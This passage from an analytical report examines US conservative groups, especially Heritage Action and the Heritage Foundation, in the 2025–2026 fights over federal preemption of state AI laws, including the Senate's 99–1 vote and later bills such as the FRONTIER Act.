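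Comparing a one-time grant with a yearly budget somewhat exaggerates the pressure, but the logic is sound. This was the most damaging argument the Foundation published against the Senate version, because it showed that the bill would probably fail at its supporters' own goal. The argument doesn't work against the House text, which would have bound California like every other state.

Cochrane and Fitzhenry also doubted that the arrangement was constitutional, because states must agree freely to the conditions on federal grants, and this bill seemed to put existing broadband grants at risk as well as new money. Obsolete read the late-June revision as removing the risk to existing grants for states that refused the new money, though Cantwell believed the Commerce Department could force them to take it. If Obsolete was right, states had a real choice and the constitutional objection was much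 weaker. The point about rich and poor states would still hold, but with less money at stake.

Cruz made the China argument more bluntly than Sacks. In the same remarks carried by The Daily BS, he said any Republican who voted to strip out the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". Sacks had argued in June, according to CIO Dive, that it was a fallacy to think the American lead was large enough to do "pretty much whatever we wanted". The argument depends on how much particular state laws would slow American developers, which neither man's quoted remarks show.

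Dorsey replied that the race depends on how many people use AI, and that Americans won't use what they don't trust. In the surveys Dorsey cited, 83% of people in China saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States, and about three in four people said they would trust AI more with safeguards such as regulation. But what people tell pollsters about regulation is weak evidence of what they will do, and none of these figures shows that state laws in particular raise trust. Dorsey also explained the gap by saying that China can compel people to use AI, which might explain high use but not high approval.

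Obsolete offered a better reply that Foundation staff did not use. It argued that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States does and had still narrowed the gap in capabilities, which counts against the idea that regulation by itself would make the United States lose the AI race. Sacks could fairly answer that China's main AI rules are national, and that the White House also wanted a single set of national rules.

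## Where did Heritage Action stand among conservative groups, and did it affect the outcome?

The Foundation sided with the populists, social conservatives and Republican governors who fought preemption, against free-market groups that usually agree with it on taxes and spending. Heritage Action's own position is less clear. Obsolete listed it among the moratorium's opponents, but no statement of its own is known. There is also no good evidence that it affected the outcome in June or December. Detailed accounts of the 99–1 vote credit the activists Mike Davis and Steve Bannon, AI safety groups, or a broad mix of opponents, and none mentions Heritage Action.

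### Who was on each side

Conservatives had several reasons to oppose the moratorium. Davis, who runs a legal advocacy group called the Article III Project, and Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts the "War Room" podcast, opposed it mainly because they distrusted big technology companies. Davis called the moratorium an "AI amnesty". He also said it would let companies ignore Florida and Texas laws against censoring conservatives, according to a list of conservative objections from Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against Big Tech.

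The Institute for Family Studies was more concerned about children and family life. In its polling, Americans opposed the moratorium by three to one, and Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points. The institute was campaigning on the issue, so the exact margins should be read with some caution. Religious leaders, including the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also wrote to Congress.

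The main issue for Republican governors was state power. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors wrote that they supported the budget bill and Trump's ambitions for AI but could not accept losing the power to protect their citizens. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also wanted to let the states experiment. The House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line conservatives, opposed the provision too.

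The Foundation shared all three concerns. Cochrane, who worked at its Center for Technology and the Human Person, had raised them together in a June article.

The groups that backed the moratorium were mostly free-market ones, including the R Street Institute, where Thierer had first proposed a moratorium, and the Abundance Institute. *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, which Erwin wrote for Digital Liberty, another free-market group, argued that AI is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, and that a vote against the moratorium would "empower Sacramento at the expense of Nashville". Trump loyalists took both sides. The chairman of Students for Trump, who also worked for an AI startup, backed the moratorium, AP reported, while Bannon fought it.

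Heritage Action's position is hard to determine because it had ties to both sides. Erwin praised the budget bill for its tax cuts, repeal of green-energy subsidies and Medicaid changes, much the same list as in Heritage Action's notice of 3 July. But Erwin called the loss of the moratorium the bill's "biggest missed opportunity", and Heritage Action did not mention that loss. Opposing the moratorium would have set Heritage Action against groups that shared its economic priorities, while supporting it would have contradicted the think tank whose policies Heritage Action exists to promote.

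### From the deal to the vote

When Blackburn and Cruz announced their five-year compromise on Sunday 29 June, the moratorium looked likely to pass. Blackburn had agreed partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report cited in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Late that night the Institute for Law & AI published its analysis suggesting that the text might not protect the state laws she cared about, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday.

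*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, describes that Monday almost hour by hour. At 8 a.m. Davis phoned Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of "War Room". Bannon had assumed Blackburn's support settled the matter, but Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original. They and their guests spent hours urging listeners to call their senators. Davis later said 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts.

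Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and promised his audience would back her if she left the deal. At about 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had left, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters she had not. She confirmed it two hours later. In her statement, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law. By 9 p.m. she and Cantwell had filed their amendment.

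Trump could still have changed the result. He had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend, and the moratorium's supporters hoped for a public statement at about 1 a.m. that would give Republicans a reason to hold firm. Davis had been pressing the White House to stay silent. No statement came, and the Senate struck the moratorium at around 4 a.m. By then Cruz himself had urged senators to remove it, blaming "outside interests" for the collapse of the deal.

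### Who got the credit

Reporters and commentators explained the defeat in noticeably different ways.

| Account | Main credit for the defeat | Heritage organization named |
|---|---|---|
| AP | A "constellation of conservatives", with Davis and Bannon prominent | The Foundation |
| Axios | State officials, conservative pundits, faith groups, unions and more than 100 advocacy groups | Neither |
| Nguyen | Davis and Bannon | Neither |
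| Transformer | AI safety groups, alongside Davis and Bannon | Neither |

Much of the evidence that Davis and Bannon caused the reversal comes from the two men themselves, but others support their account. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the two were entirely responsible. So did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, even though his own side had reason to claim some credit. However, Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. The phone campaign's 9,000 contacts also come to only about 90 per senator if callers spread them evenly.

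Transformer explains Blackburn's change of mind more convincingly, saying that she accepted the deal believing it protected children and artists and left when she learned that it might not. That fits her public statement and the objections she had been making since May. The two explanations are compatible, since the legal analysis gave her a reason to leave and Bannon's promise made it politically safer for a Republican to do so.

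The Foundation's contribution is harder to measure. AP listed it among the groups that "weighed in" and quoted Cochrane as saying that conservatives agreed on the need to beat China but had different prescriptions. Cantwell's office, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, cited opposition from organizations ranging "from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress". Democrats clearly found the Foundation's name useful as proof that the opposition was not just a liberal cause, but that doesn't show the Foundation changed any Republican's vote. Blackburn was already making her main argument in May, so she cannot have got it from Cochrane's June article.

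Even less evidence connects Heritage Action with the result. Obsolete had listed the Foundation's "advocacy arm" among the opponents a few days earlier, without describing anything it did. Yet the campaign that got the most credit was the kind Heritage Action was founded to run. By an older count, Heritage Action had more than six Sentinels for every person who contacted a senator in Davis's campaign. That Monday it was asking senators to pass the whole bill. It may have lobbied against the moratorium in private, but Nguyen's account draws on Republican staffers and lobbyists who were tracking the votes as they shifted, and they would probably have noticed a serious effort.

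### Why a few objectors were enough

The opponents needed only four Republicans to win, though the vote was 99–1. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, and an amendment needs a majority. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky brought the count to 50, Nguyen reported, and Susan Collins of Maine then signed on to the amendment. Johnson had objected too, so the opponents may have had one more vote than they needed.

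Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had also expressed concerns, according to Obsolete. Counting both as firm opponents would bring the total to only seven Republicans, but 52 voted to strike. Most of the 52 had probably been willing to accept the five-year version a day earlier, since on Monday morning there had seemed to be enough Republican votes to pass it.

Erwin said that the vote reflected an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the larger bill. This explanation is plausible, particularly since Cruz voted to strike his own provision, although Erwin had supported the provision and had a reason to play down its defeat.

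Objectors also had leverage in the House, which had passed the budget bill by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia later said that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and she threatened to oppose it when it came back from the Senate if the provision was still there. She might not have followed through, since, as Thierer told Nguyen, many Republicans feared primary challenges if they crossed Trump. But party leaders were trying to finish by 4 July and had little time to find out whether she would.

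Under these conditions, Heritage Action might have helped to move one or two wavering senators simply by announcing that it would score the amendment. But its influence is not needed to explain the four votes. Three came from senators with well-known objections of their own, and the fourth came from Collins, a moderate with little reason to fear a poor grade from Heritage Action.

### The second defeat

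Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were again circulating preemption language in November. That month the opponents lost the advantage of Trump's silence when he publicly demanded a single federal standard and warned that China would catch up without one.

Much the same coalition formed anyway. UnHerd (2025) counted Bannon, Hawley, Paul and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis on the same side as California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. After preemption was dropped, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" and said leaders were looking elsewhere, according to *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) in The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative news outlet. The article credited a coalition of Republicans and did not mention either Heritage organization.

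That probably gives Republicans too much credit. A defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Republican party would have needed seven Democrats, and each Republican who refused raised that number by one. Trump's support might still have made a difference in June, when Republicans could have kept the moratorium without any Democratic votes.

The Institute for Family Studies did more visible organizing than Heritage Action in this round. On 5 December, it and 21 other groups sent Trump a letter asking him not to sign an executive order against state AI laws. The institute reproduced the letter in *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). The signers included conservative family groups from Arizona and Kansas, as well as Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association's advocacy arm. Trump signed the order six days later.

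Neither Heritage Action nor the Foundation signed the letter. Foundation staff were publishing similar arguments that same month, so the lack of a signature is weak evidence of Heritage Action's views.

### The free-market groups regroup

In January 2026, 43 organizations asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it wrote a national framework. Their letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), had signatures from many of the right's economic groups, including Americans for Tax Reform, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, R Street, the Abundance Institute and Digital Liberty, and from technology trade associations such as NetChoice.

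Eleven state-based think tanks signed too, including the Goldwater Institute in Arizona and the Mackinac Center in Michigan. The letter argued that a few states were in effect setting rules for everyone else, though state-based groups might have been expected to defend state power. Stop Child Predators also signed, so child safety advocates were divided.

Neither Heritage organization was among the letter's 43 signatories. The Foundation's absence was predictable, because Dorsey had argued a month earlier that Congress should pass federal standards before displacing state laws, and the letter asked Congress to displace state laws first. Heritage Action's absence shows only that it did not join this campaign.

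The populists, meanwhile, moved beyond defending state laws. In May, Bannon and more than 60 other allies asked Trump to have the government vet AI models before their release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The prevailing view in the White House was still that the United States would win the AI race with light regulation and fewer state laws. In July, the AI safety group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). By then, conservatives who wanted AI rules were getting organized, well-funded help from outside the Heritage organizations.

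### Narrower preemption, and a child safety bill

Preemption's supporters in Congress also changed their approach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had championed the moratorium in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

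The draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft came much closer to the Foundation's conditions than the 2025 moratorium had, because its ban was shorter, focused on development, and came with federal rules. But industry, civil society and labor groups all objected, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

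*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that in July the two sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models. Its preemption is even narrower than the draft's. States could not impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could keep general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. After the 2025 vote, Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to testing that guess, although it offers federal rules in exchange for preemption.

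Congress had still not passed any preemption law by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Ten days earlier, Trahan had proposed rewriting the bill as "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones in force. That would defeat much of the purpose of preemption for the groups behind the January letter, since California could still set stricter rules than anyone else. It would also serve only some of the Foundation's aims, because Utah and Tennessee could keep the laws Cochrane admired, but California and Colorado could also keep theirs, and Cochrane wanted Congress to limit those two states' approach.

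Colorado had by then weakened its AI law on its own. In May it replaced the law with one based mainly on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on challenges that Broadband Breakfast attributes to Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

The House passed its child safety package, the KIDS Act, separately on 29 June 2026. The bill passed 267 to 117 but left out the "duty of care" that senators considered essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). Toscano and Hayden had objected to much the same omission in November 2025. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) pointed to a competing Senate measure as the main obstacle.

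These bills will lapse if Congress has not enacted them by early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with a Democratic House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw a chance for light federal regulation, because any bill must also survive a possible veto from Trump. Heritage Action is not known to have taken a position on the Great American AI Act or the FRONTIER Act.
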